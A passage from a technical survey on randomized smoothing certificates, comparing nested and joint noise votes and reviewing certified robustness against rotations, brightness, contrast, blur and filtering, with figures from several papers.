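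*Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency* (2024) gives an approximation that helps choose the number of outer samples. On average, n samples certify a radius of about σΦ⁻¹(p − t), where t = z·√(p(1 − p)/n) and z is the 1 − α/2 quantile of the standard normal distribution. For p = 0.90, n = 200 and α = 0.005, this gives 1.00σ, close to the 0.97σ in the table.

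### What the inner vote gains and loses

An inner vote can raise the success rate by returning the majority class even when the majority is narrow. Suppose the base classifier returns the top class on 70% of the noisy pictures for every noisy caption. A joint vote then has p = 0.70. In a nested vote with the caption outside, every inner vote returns the top class, so the success rate at r_B = 0 is 1. It is still 1 at r_B = 0.5σ_B, because Φ⁻¹(0.70) ≈ 0.52, which is greater than 0.5.

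With Gaussian noise on both sources and a budget of one standard deviation for each, the joint certificate requires p above Φ(√2), or 0.921. The nested certificate requires an inner vote of at least 84.1% on at least 84.1% of the outer samples. A classifier that gets 85% of the inner votes on 85% of the outer samples, and none on the rest, meets the nested condition but fails the joint one, because its joint p is only 0.72.

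The reverse can also happen. Suppose the inner vote is unanimous on 56% of the outer samples and 84% in favor on the other 44%. The joint p is 0.93, which is enough for the joint certificate. But the samples with 84% votes fall just short of the inner budget and count as failures, so the nested outer radius is only 0.15σ_A. The nested vote handles outer draws on which the classifier fails completely better than the joint vote does, but it does worse when many inner votes fall just short of the required radius.

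If the base classifier has a flat decision boundary across both sources, the nested certified region always contains the joint one. When p = 0.99 and the classifier depends equally on both sources, the two certificates agree at equal budgets of 1.64 standard deviations. If the adversary perturbs only one source, the nested certificate covers 3.29 standard deviations and the joint one covers 2.33. These figures assume unlimited samples in both votes, which is much harder to approach with nesting because the inner and outer sample counts multiply.

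### Swapping the sources

Exchanging the inner and outer sources gives a different classifier, which may return a different class. Suppose the base classifier never returns the top class for 40% of the noisy captions, and for each of the other 60% it returns that class on 55% of the noisy pictures. With the caption outside, the top class wins 60% of the ballots. If the pairs that give the top class are spread evenly over the pictures, the base classifier returns that class for each noisy picture with only 33% of the captions, so the top class wins no ballots with the picture outside.

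The defender has to choose the order of a nested vote before deployment, because a certificate for one order doesn't apply to the other. With a chained bound, the defender can compute both orders and keep the better result.

The order also determines which budget the defender has to fix in advance: the inner one, because it defines a success. The defender calculates the outer radius at the end, from the success rate. The inner position therefore suits a source whose budget is already known from the threat model or a physical tolerance. The outer position suits the source for which the defender wants the largest possible radius, provided there are enough outer samples.

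That condition is often hard to meet because every outer sample requires a full inner vote. If every outer sample is a success and α is 0.005, the outer radius can't exceed 1.28σ_A with 50 samples, 1.94σ_A with 200, or 3.27σ_A with 10,000. In the earlier example with a video frame (σ = 0.5) and a sound clip (σ = 0.1), suppose the defender takes 200 outer samples with 10,000 inner copies each. The radius limits are then 0.97 for the frame and 0.31 for the sound if the frame is the outer source, or 1.54 and 0.19 if the sound is. These limits account for the stricter error probability that each inner vote needs.

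A small outer sample count weakens the certificate much less for hiding noise than for Gaussian noise, because hiding noise can certify only a limited number of edits however many samples are drawn. If the noise hides each word with probability 0.9, even a success rate known to be exactly 1 certifies only six edited words. A unanimous vote of 200 outer samples also certifies six, and 50 samples certify four. For a captioned picture, this is a reason to put the text noise outside and the Gaussian image noise inside, where it benefits more from the larger sample count.

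### The cost and the error rule

With 200 outer samples and 10,000 inner copies for each, a certificate needs 2 million passes through the base classifier, while a joint vote might use 10,000. *Effects of Exponential Gaussian Distribution on (Double Sampling) Randomized Smoothing* (2024) reports that one graphics card takes about 5 seconds for 50,000 noisy copies on CIFAR-10 and about 200 seconds on ImageNet. At those speeds, the 2 million passes would take more than three minutes for a CIFAR-10 image and over two hours for an ImageNet image. Predictions without a certificate also need nested votes, though these can be smaller.

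Sampling error can make any inner certificate wrong. By the union bound, dividing the inner share of α by the number of outer samples keeps the chance of any wrong inner certificate within that share. This reduces the radius only slightly. If the top class wins an inner vote 9,900 to 100, the certified radius is about 2.23σ_B at α = 0.005 and about 2.18σ_B after dividing α by 200. For a unanimous inner vote, the radius falls from 3.27σ_B to 3.07σ_B.

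Instead of dividing α, the defender can subtract ρ from p(r_B) before computing the outer radius, where ρ is an upper bound on the probability that an inner test wrongly passes. This works because these errors can raise the apparent success rate by at most ρ. At p(r_B) = 0.90, subtracting 0.001 lowers the outer radius from 1.28σ_A to about 1.276σ_A. Subtraction is attractive for large outer votes because the inner tests don't have to become stricter as the number of outer samples grows.

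Neither correction accounts for errors in the deployed inner votes. As with a single vote, an inner change close to r_B can leave the top class with such a narrow majority that a finite vote returns the wrong class almost half the time. With a success rate of 0.90, the top class might then win only about 45% of the ballots, even without an outer change. A higher threshold is again the remedy, but a threshold of 0.6 shortens every inner radius by 0.25σ_B.

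Early stopping saves a lot of work because the inner vote's radius only has to be shown to reach r_B, not measured exactly. If r_B equals σ_B, 62 unanimous copies are enough at α = 0.000025. Voráček describes an earlier scheme that tries 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000 copies in turn, giving each attempt a quarter of the error probability. Here, 100 unanimous copies would pass at the first attempt, a hundredth of the number used in a fixed vote of 10,000. *RRISE* (2026) lists two other ways to reduce sampling: giving easy inputs fewer samples and reusing results from related classifiers. All of these methods still need fresh passes through the model at test time.

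### One inner draw is enough for soft outputs

The sample counts multiply only if the inner vote passes on a hard output. With soft outputs, the two stages again reduce to a single average over the noise for both sources. The defender can therefore draw one inner sample for each outer sample and count the labels, which is a joint vote.

*Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) samples in this way, adding noise to both the image and the network's weights and pairing each noisy image with one noisy set of weights. This takes one pass through the network per pair. A complete inner vote for each set of weights would take as many passes as the number of weight sets times the number of noisy images in each vote.

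Counting single labels also keeps the statistics simple. *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* (2020) allows base functions to take any value between 0 and 1, but assumes yes-or-no outputs when it estimates from samples. The Clopper-Pearson bound also requires yes-or-no votes, and they must be independent. Votes that share an outer sample are not independent, so 10,000 passes are better used for 10,000 separate pairs of outer and inner draws than for 200 outer samples with 50 inner draws each.

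A hard inner vote takes extra passes through the classifier, but a single draw can't replace it. Only a vote over many draws reliably gives the full outer vote to a class with a narrow majority.

Some inner votes improve accuracy without certifying anything, and these can use few samples. *DiffSmooth* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) adds Gaussian noise to an image and removes it with a diffusion model. It then adds a little fresh noise to each of several copies of the cleaned image, averages the classifier's confidence over them, and uses the resulting class as one ballot in the outer vote. The outer vote certifies against pixel changes as usual, whatever happens inside each ballot, so the inner stage needs no radius check and no share of α.

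On CIFAR-10, the method raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 42.8% to 59.2%. For 10,000 outer samples on ImageNet, removing the noise took 553 seconds and classifying the results took 11. Making ten inner predictions per cleaned image instead of one would add about 99 seconds, or 18%, to the total. An inner vote is worthwhile when preparing the outer samples takes most of the computing time.

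### Rotation outside, pixel noise inside

*Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2020) uses a nested vote to certify rotations. The adversary rotates an image by an angle γ, and the defender's outer noise then rotates it by a random angle β. Because each rotation interpolates between pixels, the result differs slightly from a single rotation by β + γ. If the two were identical, a single Gaussian vote over angles would be enough.

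Let E be an upper bound on the Euclidean length of that difference. The inner vote adds Gaussian noise to the pixels of each rotated image, and an outer sample counts as a success only if the inner certificate covers a change of length E. Here, r_B limits the interpolation error, not a perturbation that the adversary can choose freely. This error differs for every random angle, so the nested proof needs to allow a different inner change for each outer sample, which it does.

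Leaving out the inner vote gives a good practical defence but not a certificate. With 1,000 random rotations per image, accuracy on CIFAR-10 images under a rotation attack of up to 30° rose from 26% to 85%, at about one second per image. But when Fischer and colleagues computed a radius as though rotations combined exactly, they found rotations within it that changed the answer for 14 of 30 CIFAR-10 images. When they blacked out the area outside a central circle, they still found such rotations for 10 of 30. They found none when they applied a single rotation by the total angle instead of two rotations in a row.

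The nested certificate depends on keeping the interpolation error E small. Before classification, the procedure blacks out the image outside a circle and blurs the rest, which removes much of the fine detail that interpolation changes. On CIFAR-10, the largest error in a sample was 0.51 with both steps, 2.66 without the blur and 18.17 without either. Both steps were essential because, with a pixel noise standard deviation of 0.3 and 15,000 inner copies, the procedure can certify against an error of at most about 0.97.

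For their main experiments, Fischer and colleagues set E slightly above the largest error in a sample of training images. They used 1,000 images and 8,000 random angles to test how often the bound holds. For CIFAR-10, they chose E = 0.55 and found that, for at least 99% of images, the error exceeds E for at most 0.1% of random angles. They therefore subtract 0.001 from the outer success rate.

The total failure probability was 0.01. The test of E used 0.001, the outer vote used 0.004, and the inner votes shared 0.005. Each inner vote therefore had an error probability of 0.0001 with 50 outer samples and 0.000025 with 200.

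All experiments in the next table used angle noise with a standard deviation of 30°. The figures are from the corrected version of the paper because an implementation bug affected the results published at NeurIPS 2020.

| Dataset | Outer × inner samples | E | Images for which E holds | Certified accuracy at 0° | At 30° | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 200 × 10,000 | 0.45 | 99% | 89% | 85% | 22 s |
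| CIFAR-10 | 50 × 15,000 | 0.55 | 99% | 31% | 19% | 90 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 200 × 15,000 | 0.55 | 99% | 32% | 25% | 351 s |
| ImageNet, 10 classes | 50 × 2,500 | 1.35 | 99% | 64% | 50% | 100 s |
| ImageNet | 50 × 2,500 | 0.95 | 75% | 30% | 12% | 100 s |
| ImageNet | 50 × 2,500 | 1.35 | 99% | 16% | 6% | 100 s |

The outer sample count explains the improvement on CIFAR-10 from 19% to 25% at 30°. Certifying 30° requires a lower bound of about 0.842 on the success rate. To reach it, 49 of 50 outer samples (98%) must succeed, but only 182 of 200 (91%). The larger sample therefore certifies some images whose true success rate is the same in both runs but too low to certify with 50 samples. At 0°, where a bare majority is enough, quadrupling the number of outer samples adds only one percentage point.

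On MNIST, the median certified radius was 57.2°, the most that 200 unanimous outer votes can certify with this noise and error probability. Taking more outer samples could therefore raise the median, but improving the classifier could not.

In the two ImageNet rows, raising the inner budget E from 0.95 to 1.35 makes the bound valid for 99% of images instead of 75%, but halves certified accuracy at 30°. The ImageNet guarantees are also weaker than the others. Finding the largest interpolation error over all possible attack angles was too slow on large images, so Fischer and colleagues used the largest error over ten random angles. These certificates therefore formally cover only an adversary who picks rotations at random.

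The base classifier's low accuracy was a bigger obstacle than the size of the images. On the ten-class version of ImageNet, the base classifier was 78% accurate, and the nested vote certified half of the images at 30°. On the full version, the base classifier was only 38% accurate before any smoothing.

### Which image the certificate covers

A bound E that holds for most images in a dataset also works for an incoming image that an adversary may already have rotated. Fischer and colleagues tested 100 MNIST digits that an attack had rotated by up to 30°. For 91 of them, they certified that the rotated digit gets the same class as the original and that the class is correct. This guarantee can fail for the roughly 1% of images on which the bound doesn't hold.

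Computing E separately for each clean test image gives smaller bounds and better results. On ImageNet, certified accuracy at 30° was 11% with 50 outer samples and 16% with 200. These figures estimate how the classifier will perform on similar images, but they can't certify a particular new image, because its clean original is unknown.

The strongest version calculates E from the received image alone. For each pixel, it computes a range of values that covers every original that could have produced the image, then bounds the interpolation error over all those originals. On MNIST digits rotated by up to 10°, it certified 81% as having the same class as the original, taking about 25 seconds per image. On ImageNet, the ranges were so wide that E was about 40, while the inner vote can handle at most about 2.

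The same construction works for sound. Changing the volume multiplies the signal by a constant, and the only inner error comes from rounding to 16 bits. With 150 outer and 400 inner samples, the procedure certified 83 of 100 spoken commands against a volume change of 3 decibels, taking 27 seconds for each. The rounding bound held for only about three quarters of the recordings, mainly because amplification can push a signal past the largest value the format can store.

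### Newer methods and the remaining uses

For rotations of a clean test image, a grid of angles has since given much better results than an outer vote. Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020), in *TSS*, place evenly spaced angles across the attack range, for example 556 for CIFAR-10. They calculate a bound M on the pixel distance between any rotation in the range and the nearest rotation on the grid. If a vote over pixel noise gives the same class at every grid angle with a radius above M, it gives that class for every rotation in the range.

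The classifier uses only pixel noise, so each prediction takes one ordinary vote. Certification takes many votes, but each stops as soon as its radius is known to exceed M, and the whole procedure stops at the first angle that fails. Each vote can use the full α, because if the certificate is false, then some particular angle on the grid should have failed, and the test at that angle wrongly passes with probability at most α.

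| Dataset and attack range | Grid of angles | Nested vote |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ±50° | 97.4% | 82% |
| CIFAR-10, ±10° | 70.6% | 37% |
| CIFAR-10, ±30° | 63.6% | 22% |
| ImageNet, ±30° | 30.4% | 16%, random rotations only |

The figures are certified accuracies that Li and colleagues report. Part of the gap probably comes from training, because the two methods used different base classifiers. Even so, the grid is the better starting point for a defender who only needs to certify a model on clean test images. It usually took less than 200 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and between 200 and 2,000 seconds on ImageNet.

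Other methods avoid the second vote. *GSmooth* (2022) trains a network to imitate the image transformation, then adds noise inside that network so that the repeated transformation can be certified. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (Niazi, Anani and colleagues, 2026) replaces named transformations with directions in which similar images vary. It estimates these directions from an image's 500 nearest neighbours and takes one vote with larger noise along them. The certificate assumes that the shape of the noise stays fixed as estimated from the clean image, so it doesn't cover a system that estimates the shape again from an altered image. It also can't certify a classifier up to a stated number of degrees of rotation.

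A grid becomes impractical when the outer source has many parameters. Two parameters at the same spacing would need about 309,000 grid points (556²), and a grid over changes to every pixel in an image would be too large to compute. The number of outer samples in a nested vote doesn't depend on the number of parameters. A nested vote can also certify an image that has already been rotated, whereas the grid certificate is computed from the clean original.

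For rotations, a joint vote is also possible and worth trying before a nested one. By the composition theorem of Dong and colleagues, the ellipse remains valid when the pixel error depends on the random angle. A single vote with both kinds of noise therefore certifies a rotation γ if (γ/σ_A)² + (E/σ_B)² is below Φ⁻¹(p)². At the CIFAR-10 settings above, certifying 30° this way would require p above 0.982, whereas the nested vote requires about 84% of the rotations to have an inner vote above 96.7%.

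That difference matters here because 4.6% of the random angles exceed 60°, the largest rotation used in training. If the classifier failed on all of them, the joint vote could not reach 0.982, but the nested vote would lose only 4.6% of its ballots. Less angle noise would help the joint vote but would raise the required p.

Two votes can sometimes run one after the other, so that their computation adds instead of multiplying. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses one vote to choose the noise level for an image and a second to classify the image at that level. The final answer is certified to the smaller of the two votes' radii. Each vote gets half of α, and prediction takes about 60% more computation. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at radius 0.75 was 20% higher in relative terms than that of earlier methods with adjustable noise.

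The same approach could work for two sources if the classifier uses one of them only to choose among a few options. For example, a vote over noisy copies of the caption could choose one of a few image classifiers, and a second vote could then combine that classifier's outputs on noisy copies of the picture. Both radii would hold even if the caption and the picture were perturbed at once, because no change to the caption within its radius could change which classifier is chosen. If the class depends on details of how the caption and the picture fit together, the choice of classifier carries too little information.

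A nested vote makes most sense when outer samples take much more computation than inner ones. If the outer noise changes the training data, each outer sample requires training a new model, but every pass of its inner vote can reuse that model.

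## When both perturbations act on the same input

When two perturbations change the same image, the result can depend on their order, unlike edits to a caption and its picture. Suppose a pixel has the value 0.5, and the adversary adds 0.2 for brightness and multiplies by 1.4 for contrast. Applying brightness first gives 0.98, and applying contrast first gives 0.90. Similarly, pixel noise of length 0.5 grows to 0.7 if a contrast change of 1.4 follows it, but keeps its length if the noise is added last. A guarantee for changes to the same input therefore has to specify their order as well as their budgets.

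The defender sees only the altered image, so the defender's noise always comes after the adversary's changes. A certificate is easiest to derive when the attack followed by the noise is equivalent to a single change to the clean image.

### Changes that merge into one

Li and colleagues call a transformation *resolvable* if applying it twice always equals applying it once with another parameter. In symbols, if φ(x, a) is the image x transformed with parameter a, then

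φ(φ(x, a), b) = φ(x, c),

where c depends on a and b but not on the image. For a fixed a, different values of b must also give different values of c, and c must vary smoothly with b. The certificate can then ignore the pixels and compare two distributions of parameters: the noise b on the clean image, and the merged parameter c on the attacked one.

Brightness is the simplest case, because adding a and then b to every pixel is the same as adding a + b. With Gaussian brightness noise of standard deviation 0.4 and p = 0.99, the certified radius is 0.93, or 93% of the pixel range. On a CIFAR-10 image, a brightness change of that size has a Euclidean length of about 52, while pixel noise with standard deviation 0.5 certifies changes up to a length of 1.16 at the same p.

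Gaussian blur is also additive if its parameter is the squared radius of the blur. Blurring with parameter a multiplies the part of the image with spatial frequency ω by exp(−2π²aω²). A second blur multiplies it by another such factor, so the parameters add. The adversary can add blur but cannot remove it, so one-sided noise is the better choice. At p = 0.99, exponential noise certifies blur parameters up to 3.91 times its standard deviation, compared with 2.33 times for ordinary Gaussian noise.

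Li and colleagues treat brightness changes as resolvable, but their certificate leaves out clipping, and an image file cannot store values above 1. If an adversary adds 0.4 to a pixel of 0.8, the file stores 1.0, and smoothing noise of −0.4 then gives 0.6 instead of the original 0.8. The brightness change and the noise no longer add up to a single brightness change, so the certificate doesn't cover an adversary who clips.

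They also describe translation with reflection padding as additive. That holds if pixels that leave one edge re-enter at the opposite one, but not with ordinary mirror padding. Moving the row 1, 2, 3 one place to the right pushes the 3 out of the frame, and moving the row back cannot restore the 3. A defender who uses mirror or black padding can instead check every possible shift, since there are finitely many.

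Rotation fails the definition because of interpolation. A rotated pixel usually lands between grid positions, so the software blends neighbouring values. Similarly, moving the row 0, 1, 0 by half a pixel turns the bright dot into two values of 0.5, and a second half-pixel move spreads it to 0.25, 0.5, 0.25. A single one-pixel move would have kept the dot sharp. Two rotations by 15° also blend the pixels twice, so the result differs from one rotation by 30°.

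### Brightness and contrast together

Li and colleagues write a combined change as e^k(x + b), which adds b to every pixel and then multiplies by the contrast factor e^k. The defender applies the same transformation with random parameters: ε for contrast, with standard deviation σ, and η for brightness, with standard deviation τ. (Here τ is a noise level and not a decision threshold.) The noisy copy of an attacked image is

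e^ε( e^k(x + b) + η ) = e^(k+ε)( x + b + e^(−k)η ).

The right-hand side is a transformation of the clean image with contrast k + ε and brightness b + e^(−k)η. The attack shifts the contrast noise by k and the brightness noise by b, but it also rescales the brightness noise by e^(−k). If the adversary has lowered the contrast, the same brightness noise is larger relative to the image.

The certificate handles the rescaling and the shift one after the other, as in a chained bound. Rescaling comes first. If k is negative, the brightness noise becomes wider, and the least favourable classifier returns the top class only when that noise is close to zero. Its probability falls from p to

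p′ = 2Φ( e^k Φ⁻¹((1 + p)/2) ) − 1.

If k is positive, the noise becomes narrower, and the least favourable classifier returns the top class only when the noise is far enough from zero. Then

p′ = 2 − 2Φ( e^k Φ⁻¹(1 − p/2) ).

After this correction, only the two shifts remain, and the ellipse for two Gaussian sources applies with the rescaled brightness noise:

√( (k/σ)² + (b/(e^(−k)τ))² ) < Φ⁻¹(p′).

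The next table uses p = 0.99 and σ = τ = 0.4. The last column is for brightness and contrast applied in the opposite order.

| k | Contrast factor | p′ | Largest b, brightness first | Largest b, contrast first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.35 | 0.987 | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.990 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| −0.3 | 0.74 | 0.944 | 0.75 | 0.56 |

Lowering the contrast can increase the share of wrong votes far more than raising it. For k = 0.3, the wrong votes of the least favourable classifier lie in a thin strip around zero, and the narrower noise raises their share from 1% to only 1.35%. For k = −0.3, they lie in the tails, and the wider noise raises their share from 1% to 5.6%. When the brightness change comes first, the brightness budget is nevertheless larger at k = −0.3 than at k = 0.3, because the wider noise also hides a larger shift.

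A defender usually wants a guarantee for a whole range, such as every |k| up to k₀ with every |b| up to b₀. The left side of the formula above can fall as k becomes more negative, so checking only the corners of the range isn't enough. Li and colleagues therefore replace e^(−k) by 1 whenever k is negative. The left side then always grows with |k| and |b|, so checking k₀ and −k₀ at b₀ is enough. In the example, this certifies all contrast parameters between −0.3 and 0.3 together with brightness changes up to 0.56.

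### The opposite order

Suppose the adversary changes the contrast first and the brightness second, which gives e^k x + b. If the defender's noise follows the same order, the noisy copy is

e^ε( e^k x + b ) + η = e^(k+ε)x + e^ε b + η.

The brightness noise now keeps its standard deviation τ, but the random contrast noise multiplies the adversary's shift b by e^ε. This factor has no upper limit, so no fixed shift covers every case and the ellipse doesn't apply directly.

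The defender can avoid this by keeping the noise in its original order, whatever order the adversary uses:

e^ε( e^k x + b + η ) = e^(k+ε)( x + e^(−k)b + e^(−k)η ).

Both the shift and the noise now carry the factor e^(−k), which cancels when one is divided by the other. The brightness term in the condition becomes b/τ instead of b/(e^(−k)τ):

√( (k/σ)² + (b/τ)² ) < Φ⁻¹(p′).

The correction from p to p′ stays, since the noise still changes width. This condition gives the last column of the table above.

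This difference affects how to read published results. Li and colleagues prove their certificate for e^k(x + b) but state the budgets in their results for (1 + c)x + b. Their check over a range covers both orders because it never divides b by more than τ. The contrast range still has to be converted from c to k, and a change of ±40% becomes k from −0.51 to 0.34. With noise of 0.4 on both parameters and brightness changes up to 0.4, the upper end requires p above 0.963 and the lower end requires p above 0.9988, so checking only k within ±0.34 would miss the stricter requirement.

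### Adding blur and translation

Brightness, contrast, blur and translation are still resolvable when combined, provided that translation is additive. Blur and translation commute with each other and with the brightness-contrast change, so the only order that matters is whether the adversary changes brightness or contrast first.

For the combined certificate, Li and colleagues use exponential noise for blur and Gaussian noise for the rest. If the adversary blurs with parameter a and the blur noise has mean m, a share Δ = 1 − e^(−a/m) of the clean copies has less blur than any attacked copy can have. The least favourable classifier spends its votes for the top class on those copies first, as it does with copies that reveal an edited word under hiding noise. Let s be the combined length of the Gaussian shifts in standard deviations. The top class keeps at least

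Φ( Φ⁻¹((p′ − Δ)/(1 − Δ)) − s ).

This formula is the same as the one for hidden words and a noisy image, except that it lacks the leading factor of 1 − Δ. The factor disappears because the blur in an attacked copy could always have come from the clean image too.

For a majority, p′ must exceed 0.816 when a = m and nothing else changes, 0.841 when the only change is a Gaussian shift of one standard deviation, and 0.942 when both changes occur together.

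### Rotation and scaling with other changes

For rotation and scaling, Li and colleagues use a weaker property. A transformation is *differentially resolvable* if some resolvable transformation can turn the image at any parameter value into the image at any other. Adding the pixel differences between the two images always does this. For example, the image rotated by 10° equals the image rotated by 9° plus the difference between them. Nearly every transformation therefore qualifies, but the certificate is useful only if the differences are small.

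The grid of angles from the previous section keeps them small. At every grid angle, the vote over pixel noise must have a certified radius larger than the *interpolation error* M, which is the largest distance from any rotation in the attack range to the nearest rotation on the grid.

Sampling more angles cannot prove a bound on M by itself, because the distance could peak between two samples. Li and colleagues close this gap with a limit on how fast the distance can change:

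1. Divide each interval between neighbouring grid angles into smaller steps, for example 199 of them.
2. At every step, compute the squared distance to the grid rotations on either side.
3. From the image, compute a constant L that limits how fast this squared distance changes with the angle. Pixels far from the centre and areas with strong local contrast contribute the most.
4. Within each step, take the average of the squared distances at its two ends and add L times the width of the step.

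Half of that last term would be enough, so the bound is safe. The small steps require only rotating the image, not running the classifier. With 556 grid angles and 200 sample points per interval, the calculation takes less than 2 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image, and the result works for any model.

To include brightness changes, the defender adds random brightness to the pixel noise. Let σ and σ_b be the two noise levels, b₀ the brightness budget and r the length of any pixel noise the adversary adds at the end. With p now the lowest top-class probability on the grid, the condition is

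√( ((M + r)/σ)² + (b₀/σ_b)² ) < Φ⁻¹(p).

M and r add directly because the adversary's pixel perturbation can point in the same direction as the interpolation error. Brightness has its own noise, so it enters as a separate side of the right triangle. With σ = 0.5, σ_b = 0.3 and M = 0.6, rotation alone requires p above 0.885 at every grid angle. Adding a brightness budget of 0.2 raises this threshold to 0.915, and also allowing a pixel perturbation of length 0.05 raises it to 0.928. Covering the brightness change with pixel noise alone would be impractical, because the change has length 11 on a CIFAR-10 image.

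The formula covers an adversary who rotates the image, then changes its brightness, then adds noise. Brightening before rotating is a different attack, because the rotation step blacks out everything outside a central circle and only brightening afterwards lightens those black corners. With a brightness change of 0.2, the two versions of a CIFAR-10 image are about 5 apart, well outside any radius in the example. A simple remedy is for the base classifier to black out the corners after the noise, so that it handles both orders the same way.

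If the adversary adds the pixel noise before rotating, r must be multiplied by the largest factor by which the rotation can increase the distance between two images.

### Certified accuracy for single and combined changes

Li and colleagues tested 500 images per dataset with a failure probability of 0.001. In the table, "pixel noise" means an additional change with a Euclidean length of up to 0.05.

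| Changes covered | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness ±40% | 87.0% | 70.0% |
| Brightness and contrast ±40% | 82.4% | 61.4% |
| Rotation ±30° | 63.6% | 30.4% |
| Rotation ±30°, brightness ±20% | 61.4% | 26.8% |
| Rotation ±30°, brightness ±20%, pixel noise | 55.2% | 26.6% |
| Scaling ±30% | 58.8% | 26.4% |
| Scaling ±30%, brightness ±30% | 54.2% | 23.4% |
| Scaling ±30%, brightness ±30%, pixel noise | 51.2% | 22.6% |

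Adding brightness to rotation or scaling lowers certified accuracy by only two to five percentage points, since brightness has its own noise and needs no extra grid. However, the pixel-noise budget is tiny, because a length of 0.05 is equivalent to changing one pixel value by 13 of its 255 levels. These rows therefore provide little evidence of robustness against an adversary who combines a rotation with a serious pixel attack.

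Certified accuracy against blur, translation, brightness and contrast together was 58.2% on CIFAR-10 and 32.8% on ImageNet. The ImageNet limits were a squared blur radius of 10, a shift of 10 pixels, and changes of 20% each in brightness and contrast.

The benefit of the defence is also clearest under combined attacks. An undefended model can look safe under each change separately but fail badly under both. On ImageNet, an undefended model kept 49.8% accuracy under the strongest scaling attack tested, compared with 36.4% for the smoothed model. When the attack also changed the brightness, the undefended model's accuracy fell to 8.8%, while the smoothed model's stayed at 36.0%.

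Combining rotation with scaling would need a two-dimensional grid, because neither transformation is resolvable. Li and colleagues report no results for that combination. They argue that stacking more than two transformations tends to produce images that even people can hardly recognise, which is a fair reason to focus on pairs.

### General Lipschitz: a numerical route to other combinations

The derivation for brightness and contrast needed a correction specific to that pair. *General Lipschitz* (Korzh, Pautov and colleagues, 2023) replaces such derivations with a numerical procedure for resolvable transformations. The procedure follows the adversary's parameters along a path from no change to the full attack and bounds how fast the votes can change along that path.

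At each point on the path, the procedure draws random copies and calculates how quickly each one's likelihood changes as the attack grows. It then assigns votes to the copies with the fastest change until they make up the required share. This gives the worst-case classifier for a small step, the one whose vote changes fastest. Adding up these maximum changes along the path shows whether the top class could lose its majority before the end. For a single Gaussian shift, the result is the usual radius σΦ⁻¹(p).

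If the end of the path passes, every point on it does too. The limits depend on the transformation and not on the test image, so the defender computes them once. For contrast and brightness, computing them took 170 seconds. Certifying 500 ImageNet images then took 1,350 seconds, compared with 1,675 for the earlier method.

The combined perturbation must itself be resolvable, which isn't guaranteed even when each of its parts is. Gamma correction, which raises each pixel value to a power, forms a resolvable combination with contrast because a power of a multiple of x is a multiple of a power of x. It doesn't with brightness, because squaring x + b and then adding a constant cannot, in general, be written as a single power of x plus a constant.

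Korzh and colleagues report these certified accuracies on ImageNet, where a dash means that they give no result for the earlier method.

| Combined change | Korzh and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast 0.6 to 1.4, brightness ±0.4 | 62% | 59% |
| Brightness ±0.2, translation ±56 pixels | 46% | 2% |
| Gamma 0.8 to 1.4, contrast 0.6 to 2.0 | 62% | – |
| Contrast 0.8 to 1.2, translation ±25 pixels | 9% | – |
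| Translation ±3 pixels, blur 1 to 3, brightness ±0.1, contrast 0.95 to 1.05 | 20% | – |

The second row is hard to believe. Brightness and translation are both plain Gaussian shifts here, so no method can certify more from p than the ellipse does. A shift of 56 pixels along both axes has a length of 79 pixels. With the stated noise levels of 30 pixels for translation and 0.4 for brightness, the full attack is 2.69 standard deviations long and requires p above 0.996. Even a unanimous vote of the 1,000 copies used establishes only that p is above about 0.992, so the correct certified accuracy is zero if the range includes its corners.

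An error in the printed algorithm may explain this result. The algorithm multiplies the steepest change at each point on the path by that point's distance from the start, then averages the products. It should multiply by the length of the whole path instead. When the steepest change is the same everywhere, the printed version gives half the correct total, so the certified radius is twice as large as it should be. This may be only a misprint, but the translation result is what one would expect if the code has the same error, in which case the other rows would also be too high.

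Even if the code is right, a smaller problem is that the stated failure probability of 0.001 covers only the vote, not the error from estimating the procedure's limits from random samples. Korzh and colleagues analyse this error and find that it shrinks as the sample grows, but they don't subtract it from the certificate.

The dash in the last row also needs correcting. Li and colleagues did certify these four changes together, and their 32.8% is for larger translation, brightness and contrast budgets. They also used 100,000 votes per image and different training, which may explain part of the difference. The closed formula is the safer choice for combinations that have one. The numerical route is worth repairing for combinations without a closed formula, such as gamma with contrast.

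### Noise before or after a filter

A system may also process the input itself, for instance by filtering out high frequencies. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Filtered Randomized Smoothing* for classifiers that identify how a radio signal encodes its data. They found that clean signals concentrate in low frequencies, while common attacks spread over a wide range.

If the noise comes before the filter, the filter is simply part of the base classifier, and the radius is still σΦ⁻¹(p). The filter can help by removing some of the defender's own noise, which may raise p. If the filter comes first, the noise protects the filtered signal, and the certificate has to be converted back to the original one. Let K be the filter's *Lipschitz constant*, the most by which it can multiply the distance between two inputs. The radius for the original signal is then

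σΦ⁻¹(p)/K.

For a linear filter, K is its largest gain at any frequency. A low-pass filter that leaves low frequencies unchanged has K = 1, so filtering first does not increase the radius for a given p. It does protect better against some attacks. The paper's second-order filter reduces a component at twice its cut-off frequency to about 24% of its size, so the certificate covers perturbations about four times as large if they are confined to that frequency.

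Training on filtered signals, without any smoothing, raised accuracy under two common attacks by about 20% on average compared with ordinary training. At the chosen cut-off, the filter removed only slightly more of the attack than of the signal, an average of 2.47 decibels compared with 1.94. Signals with single-sideband modulation lost 9.79 decibels while the attack on them lost 2.99, so the filter made the attack stronger relative to the signal. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless report higher certified accuracy for the filtered, smoothed classifiers than for ordinary smoothing.

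A filter doesn't certify against a second source, but the same division by K shows in many cases how the order of the perturbations affects the certificate. If the adversary adds pixel noise and then raises the contrast by a factor of up to 1.4, K is 1.4, and a radius of 0.7 for the final image covers initial noise only up to 0.5. Gaussian blur never increases the distance between two images if they wrap round at their edges, so a certificate for noise added after a blur also covers the same amount of noise added before it.

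### Noise shaped by similar images

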